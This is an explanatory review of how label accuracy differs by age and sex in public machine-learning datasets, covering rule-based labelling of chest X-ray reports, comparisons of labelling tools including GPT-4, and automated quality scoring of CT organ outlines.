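# Differences in Label Quality by Gender and Age in Public Machine-Learning Datasets

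## What label quality means and how it can differ between groups

Label quality is the accuracy of the answers stored in a dataset, and it can differ between groups of people. In MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, software uses the radiologist's written report to decide whether to label an image "No Finding", meaning normal. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist reviewed 1,200 reports that the software had labeled "No Finding" and judged the label correct for 64.1% of them. Accuracy was lowest for patients aged 80 and over and did not differ significantly between women and men.

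### Where labels come from

A machine-learning dataset holds items, like scans, photographs or sentences, with a label for each. The label (or annotation) is what the dataset records as the right answer for the item, such as a diagnosis, a box around a pedestrian, the outline of a kidney, or a rating of how angry a sentence sounds. Whoever makes the label is the annotator.

Experts usually annotate specialised material. They are expensive and few, and Beck (2025) warns in *Improving Annotation Quality* that project teams that assume their labels are always correct can overlook bias in them. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are cheap and quick to find, but there is more doubt about how careful they are. Software can also annotate. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the CheXpert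 labeller, which produced the MIMIC-CXR labels, applies fixed rules to the text of a radiology report, without using the image, to label 14 common findings.

In many labelling projects, a program proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. This saves time, but people tend to accept the proposed label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* while relabelling four widely used sets of photographs. They collected answers with and without a proposed class and found a clear bias towards the proposed class in Pascal VOC and for kitchen items in COCO, but little or none in the street scenes of KITTI.

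Some labels are rather accidental. Researchers still use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the standard test of image recognition. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), each picture was typically labeled with the search query that had retrieved it, and the label often did not name the most prominent object in the picture.

Training and testing both treat the recorded label as correct. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model to shrink the difference, so a wrong label influences the model as much as a right one. To test the model, developers hold back part of the data and count how often the model reproduces the label. Beck gives the example of an annotator who mistakes construction vehicles in satellite images for a sign of industrial activity. A model trained on such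 labels learns the same mistake, and if the test labels contain it too, the score will not reveal it.

### The person in the data and the person who labels

The subject is the person an item shows or describes, and the annotator is the person who labels it. Suppose a 25-year-old woman rates the facial expression of a 70-year-old man in a photograph. A researcher can ask whether labels are less accurate for subjects like him, or whether a different annotator, such as a 60-year-old man, would have chosen another label for the same face. People often call both questions "gender bias in annotation", but they need different evidence. To answer the first, the researcher needs trustworthy labels to compare with, sorted by the subjects' group. To answer the second, the researcher needs several groups of annotators to label the same items. When rule-based software does the labelling, only the first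 question applies, because there is no annotator gender or age to study.

### Error, noise and bias

A label error occurs when an item's recorded label, ỹ, differs from its correct label, y. The error rate for group g is P(ỹ ≠ y | g), the probability that an item from that group is mislabeled.

Label noise is random when every item within a group is equally likely to be mislabeled. Label bias consists of errors whose rate or direction differs systematically between groups. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) define bias slightly more narrowly. They would not call it bias if one group simply has more random errors, and they class the poor chest X-ray labels of the oldest patients as mainly random noise. They use "bias" only for errors with a pattern inside the group, such as doctors' systematic underdiagnosis of a disease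 in women.

Petersen and colleagues explain that when label errors are purely random, a model may still learn the correct boundary between ill and healthy, though it needs more examples to do so. Its true performance may then be better than its test score. Systematic errors move the boundary itself, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. As Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) note in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

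Direction is easy to overlook. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly ill | 200 | 200 |
| Ill, but labelled healthy | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy, but labelled ill | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong labels in total | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Labelled ill | 140 | 260 |

The labels for women and men have the same error rate, but they mark 14% of women and 26% of men as ill when the true figure is 20% for both. A model trained on these labels would learn a false difference between women and men, and an audit that compared only error rates would not detect the problem.

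### Measuring label quality

The most direct measure of label quality is accuracy, the share of recorded labels that match a reference label. Researchers trust the reference label enough to test others against it. Experts usually make it, and papers often call it the gold standard. Accuracy does not show the direction of errors, so both groups in the table score 90%. It is also only as reliable as the reference. In the study *VisualCheXbert* (2021), radiologists who read only the written reports and radiologists who looked at the X-rays agreed poorly on "No Finding", scoring 0.381 where 1 would be full agreement. Software that matched the report readers perfectly would still agree poorly with the image readers.

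Positive predictive value measures only the share of items with a given label that deserve it. The 64.1% for "No Finding" is one example. It is easy to measure because the checker only needs to look at items with that label, but it therefore misses every case that should have received the label and did not. In the invented table, the label "ill" has a positive predictive value of 86% for women (120 of 140) and 69% for men (180 of 260). By this measure, the women's labels are better, although 80 of the 100 overlooked illnesses are in women.

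Checking an outline of an organ or tumour requires a measure of overlap, such as the Dice score. This is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If an expert's outline covers 100 pixels, the dataset's covers 80 and they share 72, the score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.8. The score ranges from 0 for outlines that do not overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

The same outlining error lowers the Dice score more for a small organ than for a large one, which complicates comparisons between women and men. If the surface of a spherical organ is drawn 1 mm too far in all the way round, the Dice score (here calculated from volumes) is 0.92 for a radius of 20 mm and 0.84 for a radius of 10 mm. In *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025), a uniform 1 mm error produced different average scores for men and women because their organ sizes differ,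 and the gap was largest for small structures. Correcting the score for size reduced the gap to nearly zero for large and medium structures and to 0.02 for small ones. A small Dice gap between the sexes is therefore weak evidence of worse outlining. Dice can also miss differences in shape. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates how two outlines can overlap the reference equally well and get the same score when only one of them matches its shape.

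Often there is no reference label, so researchers measure how much annotators agree with each other instead. Raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same answer, is misleadingly high when one answer is very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same labels had been assigned to the items by chance: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). A value of 1 means no disagreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, which is useful when each crowd worker has seen only some of the items.

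Alpha drops sharply when a label is rare. If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 comments as hostile and have 5 of those in common, they agree on 90 comments, but alpha is only about 0.45. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four text studies with raw agreement above 85% and alpha below 0.45. In all four, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. So if a label is rare for women and common for men, alpha can be lower for women even when annotators disagree on the same share of items in both groups.

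Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they share a misconception, as *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out about education data. For example, if every annotator sees older faces as sadder than they are, alpha will still be high.

### How common label errors are

The best-known general estimate of label errors comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio with confident learning, a method that flags a label as suspect when a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different one. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, ranging from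 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% in QuickDraw (quick doodles).

Northcutt and colleagues found that 5.8% of the labels on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images were wrong. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the labels that their method did not flag. Volkov and colleagues, whose trained annotators relabelled the whole set, put the figure at about 12%. Even complete relabellings can disagree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares that relabelling with an earlier one and reports error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two agreed on whether the original label was correct for only 86% of the images.

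When annotators have to find objects as well as name them, their most common error is missing some. Penquitt and colleagues ended up with 40% more objects than the original labels had in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and 60% more in KITTI, while wrong class names mostly stayed below 1%. The number of missing objects depends on which objects one thinks should be labeled. In COCO, it was 44% of the original count, but only 7% when the researchers left out small objects and those that annotators were less sure about.

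A dataset's overall error rate can also hide large differences within it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, reports an overall error rate of about 10.5%, but the rate for letters is 31%, largely because letters are hard to tell from memos. Errors may be just as uneven between women and men, or between young and old people, and a single rate for the whole dataset would not show it. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* that label errors also distort measures of a model's fairness, most of all for the smaller group.

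### Sorting people by gender and age

Datasets assign people to groups in ways that are not interchangeable. Recorded sex is the entry in a medical file. Perceived gender is an annotator's guess, typically from a photograph. Self-reported gender is what the person states. Perceived gender is itself a label and can be wrong, so a study that groups photographs by it is partly using one set of labels to evaluate another. If annotators guess gender less reliably for small children, for example, some subjects will be put in the wrong group and the comparison will be less accurate. Self-reports can also be unreliable when the person is a paid annotator. Beck cites an experiment in which, at some levels of pay, crowd workers gave a different gender to qualify for a study.

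Studies usually group ages into bands such as 18–40 or 80 and over, mainly because a dataset may contain only a handful of 83-year-olds. With photographs, nobody can guess an age to the year anyway. But wide bands hide differences within them, and studies with different cut-offs are hard to compare. Age can also distort comparisons by gender. If the women in a dataset are older than the men and labels are worse for old people, a comparison by sex alone will show a gap that is due to age, which is why Petersen and colleagues recommend looking at finer subgroups.

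### What a measured difference can mean

If an audit finds that labels are less accurate for one group, one explanation is careless or biased labelling. The correct label could have been determined, but the annotator or the software's rules got it wrong more often for that group. In that case, better instructions, more checking or better software should close the gap.

Label quality can also differ between groups because some items are inherently harder to label correctly. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may complicate the work of both the software and the radiologist who checked it. Breast tissue can obscure parts of a chest X-ray. One of the photographs that Northcutt and colleagues' method wrongly flagged shows a male whose exact age cannot be determined. Extra care does little in such cases, but a different kind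 of information might help, such as a biopsy result instead of a visual examination of the skin. Whatever the cause of the errors, a model trained on them learns from worse labels for that group.

The remaining possibility is that annotators legitimately disagree. There may be no single right answer to whether a comment is offensive or a face looks annoyed, and in that case a "label error" may only be a difference between two reasonable readings. Beck separates objective tasks, where the aim is to find the true label, from subjective ones, where the disagreement itself is informative. James likewise suggests that for subjective tasks it may be better to keep the spread of answers than to force a single one. Many tasks fall in between, and it is often unclear beforehand how much of the disagreement is error.

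These explanations can all be true at once, and the dataset itself cannot show which ones are. Petersen and colleagues consider it impossible to detect label bias from observational data alone, because a recorded difference between groups could be real or a product of the labelling. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as a new reading by specialists, a related health outcome that doctors recorded separately, or an experiment designed for the purpose.

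## Chest X-ray labels extracted from written reports

Three of the largest public collections of chest X-rays are CheXpert (from Stanford Hospital), MIMIC-CXR (from a hospital in Boston) and ChestX-ray14 (from the US National Institutes of Health). Together they hold more than 700,000 images, and software extracted nearly all of the labels from radiologists' written reports. An error in a label can therefore come from the radiologist or from the software. Studies comparing age groups and sexes have mostly measured the software's errors.

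### How a report becomes a label

A radiologist examines the X-ray and writes a report for the doctor who ordered it. The report usually has a "Findings" section, which describes the image in detail, and an "Impression" section, which summarizes the most important points. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019) describes a program that turns the Impression into labels in three steps.

The program first searches the text for phrases on a long list that radiologists compiled. The list covers 12 pathologies and devices such as pacemakers. Many phrases can count as a mention of the same pathology. For example, "heart failure" counts as a mention of edema (fluid in the lungs), and "infection" as a mention of pneumonia, according to *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025).

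Next, the program classifies each mention as negative, uncertain or positive, using rules about the grammar of the sentence. It applies some of the uncertainty rules before the negation rules. For example, in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall), the rule for "cannot exclude" marks the condition as uncertain before the negation rule for "exclude" can wrongly mark it as absent. The program classifies a mention that matches no rule as positive.

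Finally, the program combines the mentions of each pathology into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. A pathology that is never mentioned gets a blank. The program assigns "No Finding" if it has classified no pathology as positive or uncertain, so an illness described only in words that are not on the list does not prevent that label.

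Irvin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (positive predictive value) with recall (the share of true cases that the program finds) and has a maximum of 1. For detecting mentions, the program scored 0.969 across all 14 labels. Its lowest score on a single label was 0.769, for "No Finding".

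In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) labelled MIMIC-CXR by running the CheXpert program and a similar tool, NegBio, on one section of each report. They used the Impression, which 83.2% of reports had, and otherwise the Findings or the last section. A radiologist labelled 687 reports for comparison. The CheXpert program was very good at detecting mentions of pneumonia (F1 0.956) but poor at recognising when the reporting radiologist was unsure about it (F1 0.473).

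ChestX-ray14 expanded a smaller dataset, described in *ChestX-ray8*, that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) labelled with two existing tools for finding disease names in medical text. They searched the Findings and Impression sections of each report, then used hand-written grammar rules to discard negated and uncertain mentions. They counted a report as normal if the tools found no disease or if the text contained the concept "normal" or "normal size". Taken literally, that rule would count a report of a normal-sized heart and a broken rib as normal. They had no reference labels for their own reports, so they tested the method on reports from Indiana, where precision was 0.90 and recall 0.91. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, later studies found the ChestX-ray14 labels significantly less accurate than first reported.

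### Where the rules break

Suppose a radiologist writes this (invented) report about an 84-year-old woman:

One chest X-ray report lists a small left pleural effusion and severe degenerative changes in the spine under "Findings." Under "Impression," it lists a stable heart size, known heart failure, old right rib fractures, and findings at the left base that may be atelectasis or consolidation.

The CheXpert program would handle it roughly as follows.

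| Words in the report | What the radiologist means | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion | There is a little fluid around the left lung | Nothing, because the phrase is not in the Impression |
| Severe degenerative changes in the spine | The spine is badly worn | Nothing, for the same reason, and no label exists for it |
| Heart size is stable | The heart is as enlarged as it was last time | Enlarged heart: uncertain |
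| Known heart failure | An old diagnosis, with no fluid in the lungs today | Edema: positive |
| Atelectasis versus consolidation | Part of the lung has probably collapsed, but fluid or pus may be filling it | Both: uncertain |
| Old right rib fractures | The ribs broke years ago and have healed | Fracture: positive |

The program misses the fluid around the lung and records edema that is not present. The fracture label is technically correct but does not distinguish a healed rib fracture from a new one. For "atelectasis versus consolidation", Irvin and colleagues found that radiologists who looked at the images often judged atelectasis to be present and consolidation absent.

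Now suppose that the Findings are the same but the Impression contains only the sentence "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process", which Johnson and colleagues give as an example of a report that gets the label "No Finding". In a 25-year-old this usually means that the chest is healthy, but for the 84-year-old it means only that nothing new is wrong. She enters the dataset as a normal case despite the fluid and the worn spine.

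Errors also occur in short, simple sentences. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report with the Impression "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The program labelled the patient as having pneumonia.

### The check of 1,200 "No Finding" reports

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, the source of the 64.1% figure at the start of the previous section, examines these errors by group in the most detail. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert program had marked "No Finding", with about 200 from each combination of recorded sex and three self-reported ethnic groups (White, Black and Other). One of the authors, a board-certified radiologist, read each report without seeing the X-ray or any other information about the patient and decided whether it described a normal chest.

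Label accuracy differed significantly by age, but not by sex, ethnicity, or combinations of sex and ethnicity. Labels were most accurate for patients aged 18 to 40 and least accurate for those over 80.

The sample was balanced by sex and ethnicity but not by age. If its ages mirrored those in the dataset, only about 90 reports came from patients over 80, so the exact accuracy for that group is uncertain. The check measured only positive predictive value, so although the results for women and men were similar, the program could still have marked healthy patients of one sex as ill more often than those of the other.

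Zhang and colleagues then looked for evidence outside the reports. They linked 42,877 X-rays to patient records from the same hospital stays and chose three outcomes that should go with a normal X-ray: surviving the hospital stay, staying no more than 10 days in total, and staying no more than 7 days after the X-ray. They also trained a model on the "No Finding" labels to estimate how likely each X-ray was to be normal. If the labels overstate a group's health, patients in that group should have worse outcomes than other patients with the same estimate.

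The model's estimates were about equally reliable for all groups when measured against the original labels, but not against the outcomes. Among patients with the same estimate, death rates differed somewhat by age and were higher for the "Other" ethnic group. The chance of a long stay differed significantly between age groups.

This test could not settle whether the age pattern comes from biased labels or from differences in care, and the paper leaves the question open. The test assumes that people with equally healthy chests have the same outcomes in every group, which is doubtful for age. An 85-year-old with a clear X-ray may die of something a chest X-ray would not show, and hospitals may keep older patients for longer or shorter periods for reasons unrelated to their lungs. The outcomes also conflict, since patients over 80 died in hospital more often than those aged 18 to 40 (about 10%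 against 3%), but a slightly larger share of them went home or died within 10 days (71% against 69%).

### Four labelling tools compared

Santomartino and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*, covered all 14 labels and four tools. They used 692 MIMIC reports, balanced by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and 3,665 reports from Indiana University. Three radiologists labelled the reports by hand for comparison. The tools were the CheXpert program; RadReportAnnotator, which learns from labelled examples; cTAKES, which mixes rules with machine learning; and GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. The table shows the share of labels that matched the radiologists'.

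| Tool | Indiana reports | MIMIC reports |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| RadReportAnnotator | 82.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| cTAKES | 84.7% | 88.7% |

These figures are not fully comparable because the researchers scored some tools on fewer labels than others. On the MIMIC reports, they scored CheXpert and cTAKES on 9,688 labels, GPT-4 on 7,336 and RadReportAnnotator on 3,114.

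Error rates differed significantly between age groups for every tool on both datasets, except RadReportAnnotator on MIMIC. CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES had their highest error rates for patients over 80, with a mean of 15.8%. GPT-4 had its highest error rate, 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80. The paper's conclusion about bias covers older patients but not differences between women and men.

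### Why the labels get worse with age

In both studies, labels are worse for older people. One explanation, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is that older people have more illnesses. The other is that the labeling tools are weak and a better one would handle the same reports.

Part of the gap would arise even if the reports for every group were equally hard to label. When a group has few healthy patients, even a small error rate produces many false "No Finding" labels relative to true ones, so a smaller share of those labels is correct. In MIMIC-CXR, the program assigned "No Finding" to 63% of the images of patients aged 18 to 40 and 23% of the images of patients over 80.

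This effect was strong in the 687 reports that Johnson and colleagues checked. They had chosen the sample to contain plenty of disease, and only 30 of the reports were truly normal. The program labeled 26 of these "No Finding", but it also gave that label to about 42 of the other 657, an error rate of around 6%. As a result, only 38% of its "No Finding" labels were right. At the same error rates, about 93% would be right in a group where half the patients were healthy, and 60% in a group where only a tenth were.

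These rates would give about 90% correct labels in a population where 40% of patients were healthy, so they do not fully explain why Zhang and colleagues found only 64.1%. Perhaps the radiologist who checked the 1,200 reports counted chronic changes, such as a worn spine, as findings, while the one who checked the 687 followed the conventions of the CheXpert program. If so, the age gap in the 1,200 reports partly reflects the program's narrow definition of a finding, because older people have more chronic changes.

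The error rates that Santomartino and colleagues measured cover all 14 labels, so this problem with precision does not affect them in the same way. The number of illnesses still affects them, because a tool easily gets a label right if the report does not mention the condition, and the reports of healthy young people mention few conditions. If a tool misclassified one mention in four and made no other errors, it would get 3.6% of the 14 labels wrong for a report with two mentions and 12.5% for a report with seven, although it handles each mention equally well.

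GPT-4's results are the best evidence that weak tools are also responsible for the high error rates among patients over 80. GPT-4's error rate peaked at 8.3%, among patients aged 60 to 80, so its rate for patients over 80 was at most 8.3%, while the other three tools averaged 15.8%. If the oldest patients' reports were simply too hard, GPT-4 should have done badly on them too. The tools were not scored on identical sets of labels, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is large.

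A study of US veterans also suggests that age alone does not determine label quality. Chandrashekar and colleagues compared CheXpert with CheXbert, a newer tool trained on CheXpert's labels and expert annotations. On MIMIC-CXR, both tools assigned "No Finding" to 18,951 examinations but disagreed about another 56,921, a quarter of the dataset. On X-rays from a veterans' hospital system in Boston, they disagreed about only 4.1%, although 77% of those examinations were of people over 60, compared with 59% in MIMIC-CXR. The veterans were outpatients, so they were probably less ill, and 93% were men. How ill patients are and how a hospital writes its reports may matter as much as age.

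So at least some of the errors for old patients are avoidable, but it is unknown how many. A researcher could find out by comparing young and old patients whose reports mention the same number of conditions.

Santomartino and colleagues advise training labelling tools on more diverse and more recent data, according to *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, AuntMinnie's news article about their study. This could help RadReportAnnotator but not the CheXpert program, which does not learn from data. Someone would have to write better rules for CheXpert or replace it.

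### What a check against the report leaves out

In both studies, radiologists checked the labels against the written reports without seeing the X-rays. A "No Finding" label would therefore count as correct even if the original radiologist had overlooked a tumour. If radiologists overlook disease more often in one group, that group's labels will be less accurate, and this check would not detect it. This matters for the dispute over whether X-ray models underdiagnose some groups.

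Reports also omit things the radiologist saw. Radiologists write for a doctor who knows the patient, and may not repeat an old condition unrelated to the reason for the X-ray. This probably happens more with older patients, who have more of these conditions, but neither study measured it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists' conclusions and reports could be biased, and that better text software would not remove that bias.

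Irvin and colleagues tested how well report labels match the images. They had eight radiologists annotate 500 X-ray studies directly, then compared the program's labels for five diseases with the majority vote of five of those radiologists. When they counted every uncertain label as correct, the program's labels were about as good as a single radiologist's for most of the diseases. When they counted every uncertain label as wrong, the labels did worse on all five diseases than a model trained on such labels. The treatment of uncertain labels therefore makes a large difference. Irvin and colleagues report these results by disease, not by age or sex.

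Chandrashekar and colleagues compared report labels with the diagnosis codes in the veterans' medical records. About two thirds of the diagnoses of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) had no matching positive finding in a radiology report. Not all are label errors, because doctors also diagnose from other tests and from symptoms, but the result gives a rough idea of how much a report can leave out.

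### Newer language models

Labelling software has improved since the CheXpert program came out in 2019, but tests of newer tools provide little information about accuracy by age and sex. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim trained a small language model on reports that experts had labelled and tested it on the 687 MIMIC reports. It scored an average F1 of 0.901, against 0.886 for the CheXpert program and 0.905 for CheXbert. The language model did better on conditions with longer and more complex descriptions. This might help older patients if their reports are longer, but Abdullah and Kim compared the tools by disease rather than by age.

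Mahyoub, Dougherty and Shukla (2025) report results by sex and age in *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*. They gave the model a few labelled examples and asked it whether a report described a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. After a hospital network in New Jersey started using the system, they checked 200 reports, half of them positive. The F1 score was 0.970 for women and 0.972 for men. It fell to 0.823 for patients aged 90 and over, but only 10 of the reports came from that group, so two wrong labels would be enough to produce that score. The task was also much simpler than assigning the 14 labels of the X-ray datasets, because it involved only one condition.

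The largest test on children's reports is by Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?* They tested the CheXpert program, CheXbert and four commercial medical-text systems on 95,008 reports from a children's hospital. The commercial systems' accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%, while CheXpert and CheXbert both scored 56%.

These lower numbers are not comparable with the 90% or so that CheXpert achieved on adults' reports, because Hegde and colleagues had no expert labels and treated the majority vote of the six tools as the right answer. A tool that was right when most others were wrong therefore lost points, and an error that most tools shared counted as correct. The votes were also not independent, since CheXbert had learned partly from CheXpert's output. The study shows that the tools often disagree about children's reports. Agreement,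 corrected for chance, was only 0.35 when the researchers left out cases in which all six tools found no mention of a condition. The study does not show how often each tool is wrong, and because the researchers reported accuracy only by disease and by tool, it does not show whether the labels are worse for girls or boys.

Nobody appears to have repeated Santomartino and colleagues' age breakdown for chest X-ray reports with a newer language model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer errors, but it is unknown whether the gap between young and old patients has closed. A partial test would take little work, since Zhang and colleagues have published their radiologist's verdicts on the 1,200 reports. It would show whether a newer model recognises the false "No Finding" labels, and whether it does so as well for patients over 80 as for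 younger ones.

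## Organ and tumour outlines drawn with software

Chest X-ray labels mostly record whether a disease is present. A model that measures a tumour or helps plan radiotherapy must also locate the tumour, so its training data must contain outlines. CT and MRI scans are stacks of images, often a hundred or more per patient, and an annotator has to outline each organ or tumour on every image that shows it. Few projects can pay experts to do this for thousands of patients. In most large datasets, software draws the outlines and people correct some of them.

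### Who draws and who checks

A project typically starts with a small set of scans that experts have outlined by hand. Developers train a model on these scans and use it to outline the rest. Experts then check some of the results, and the outlines that nobody corrects stay in the dataset as pseudo-labels. Researchers often call the expert outlines gold labels and the model's outlines silver labels.

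The amount of checking varies widely. AbdomenAtlas has outlines of 32 organs and tumours on about 9,000 CT scans, and its makers reported finishing them in three weeks. TotalSegmentator has outlines of 104 structures on about 1,200 CT scans. *Quality Sentinel* (Chen, Zhou and Yuille, 2024) reports that the final expert check of TotalSegmentator covered only 100 scans.

CSpineSeg is a collection of 1,255 MRI examinations of the neck from Duke University. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) report in *False Confidence* that about 40% of the examinations have expert outlines, which a researcher without medical training drafted and one of six radiologists revised. A model outlined the remaining 60%, and nobody reviewed those outlines.

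MAMA-MIA, a collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 women with cancer, involved far more human work. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations*, had a model outline the main tumour in every scan. Sixteen experts then corrected the outlines for scans that had no expert version. The researchers published the automatic and expert outlines side by side, so anyone can calculate how good the automatic ones are.

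Most pseudo-labels have no reference outline to compare with, so their Dice scores cannot be calculated directly. The alternatives are to pay experts for new outlines or to estimate the score.

### How Quality Sentinel predicts a Dice score

Quality Sentinel is a model that predicts the Dice score an outline would get against a correct one. Its input is one image from a CT scan, an outline on that image and the name of the organ that the outline should show. The name identifies which organ the annotator meant when an outline spills over into a neighbouring one. To score a whole organ, Quality Sentinel averages its predictions for ten evenly spaced images.

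To train such a model, Chen and colleagues needed millions of outlines of known quality, including many bad ones. They took an existing outlining model and trained it further on DAP Atlas, a set of 533 CT scans with 142 labelled structures. They saved ten copies of the model during training, the first after 10 passes through the data and the last after 500. All ten copies outlined the same scans, and the results ranged from bad in the early copies to good in the late ones. The Dice score between each result and the dataset's own label became the "true" score that Quality Sentinel was trained to predict.

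A weakness is that software drew the DAP Atlas labels too. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training Quality Sentinel twice. They used the first version to pick the 50 scans whose labels it rated highest, 25 of men and 25 of women. From these they made about 4 million pairs of images and outlines and trained the final version on most of them.

The training procedure penalises two kinds of mistake. One penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and the true score. Used alone, it makes the model guess the most common range of scores for almost everything, which is no help in finding the worst labels. The other penalty therefore concerns order. The procedure pairs up outlines of the same or similar organs and calculates

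ranking loss = max(0, (p₁ − p₂) × (t₂ − t₁) + m)

where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted scores, t₁ and t₂ the true ones and m a small margin. Suppose the true scores are 0.9 and 0.7. If the model predicts 0.85 and 0.75, the product is 0.10 × (−0.20) = −0.02, and the loss is zero for any margin up to 0.02. If it predicts 0.75 and 0.85, the product is +0.02 and the model pays a penalty for ranking the worse outline higher.

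On test scans, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.902 with the true ones, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. A plain version without the organ names, the ranking loss or the second round of training reached 0.797. Most of the last improvement, from 0.855 to 0.902, came from the second round. Chen and colleagues also tested the model on BTCV, a dataset outlined by hand, after deliberately damaging the outlines. The correlation was 0.850 for shrunken outlines and 0.775 for expanded ones.

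A high correlation means that the predictions rise and fall with the true scores, but it does not rule out a constant error for one group. If the model rated every woman's outlines 0.02 too low, the correlation would hardly change.

### The result for TotalSegmentator

Chen and colleagues applied Quality Sentinel to the abdominal organs in 12 datasets. They treated a predicted score below 0.8 as inadequate, since human annotators usually agree with each other more closely than that. TotalSegmentator had a mean predicted score of 0.901, and 8.0% of its abdominal labels fell below 0.8. Livers scored highest (0.941) and gallbladders lowest (0.794). Most of the smaller datasets outlined by hand scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

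TotalSegmentator also includes patient information, so Chen and colleagues could compare groups. Labels were better for men than for women (p < 0.001) and for younger patients than for older ones (p < 0.05). Chen and colleagues suggest that severe or complicated illness in some patients hides the organs and makes them harder to outline.

The text of the paper gives these p-values but not the size of either gap. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not differ. In a dataset of this size, a tiny difference can produce a very small p-value. If the 1,204 scans were split equally between men and women and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.019 between the sexes would be enough for a p-value of 0.001, and a gap of 0.011 would be enough for 0.05. The true gaps may be larger, but the p-values do not show whether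 they are.

The same group has since reworked the tool and renamed it SegAE. In *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the same correlation of 0.902 and the same overall figures for TotalSegmentator. They also found that 12.6% of the labels they tested in AbdomenAtlas fall below 0.8. The newer paper doesn't include the comparison by sex and age, and no other group appears to have repeated it.

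### Why the gap may not lie in the labels

Quality Sentinel's scores are predictions, so a difference between men's and women's scores has two parts:

gap in predicted scores = gap in true quality + gap in prediction error

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their model is equally accurate for both sexes. If it scored only women's outlines 0.02 too low, the scores for men and women would differ by 0.02 even if their outlines were equally good. They balanced the training data by sex, which should help, but the test set had only five women and five men.

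Organ size could also produce a gap, because the same drawing error lowers the Dice score more in small organs. Quality Sentinel was trained to predict Dice scores, so its estimates probably show the same effect. Some of the difference may therefore reflect women's smaller organs, even if annotators and software outlined both sexes equally precisely.

If the DAP Atlas labels that the model learned from were worse for women, the "true" scores in training were also less trustworthy for women, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to predict which way the error would go, because the model might give low scores to accurate outlines of women's organs or high scores to outlines that repeat the mistakes in DAP Atlas.

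People outlined all 489 scans in KiTS, a collection from kidney cancer patients, yet Quality Sentinel's mean predicted score for the labels was only 0.867, and 11.3% scored below 0.8. Both figures are worse than TotalSegmentator's. The KiTS annotators labelled the kidney and the tumour separately, so a correct kidney outline could have a large piece missing. Quality Sentinel was trained on healthy organs and scored the missing piece as an error.

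Older patients more often have diseased organs, and a model that has learned what healthy organs look like may give a correct outline of a diseased one a low score. That would lower the average score for older patients even if their labels had no errors. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that illness makes outlining harder, which would produce the same pattern.

They also compared the sexes and the age groups separately, so part of one gap could come from the other.

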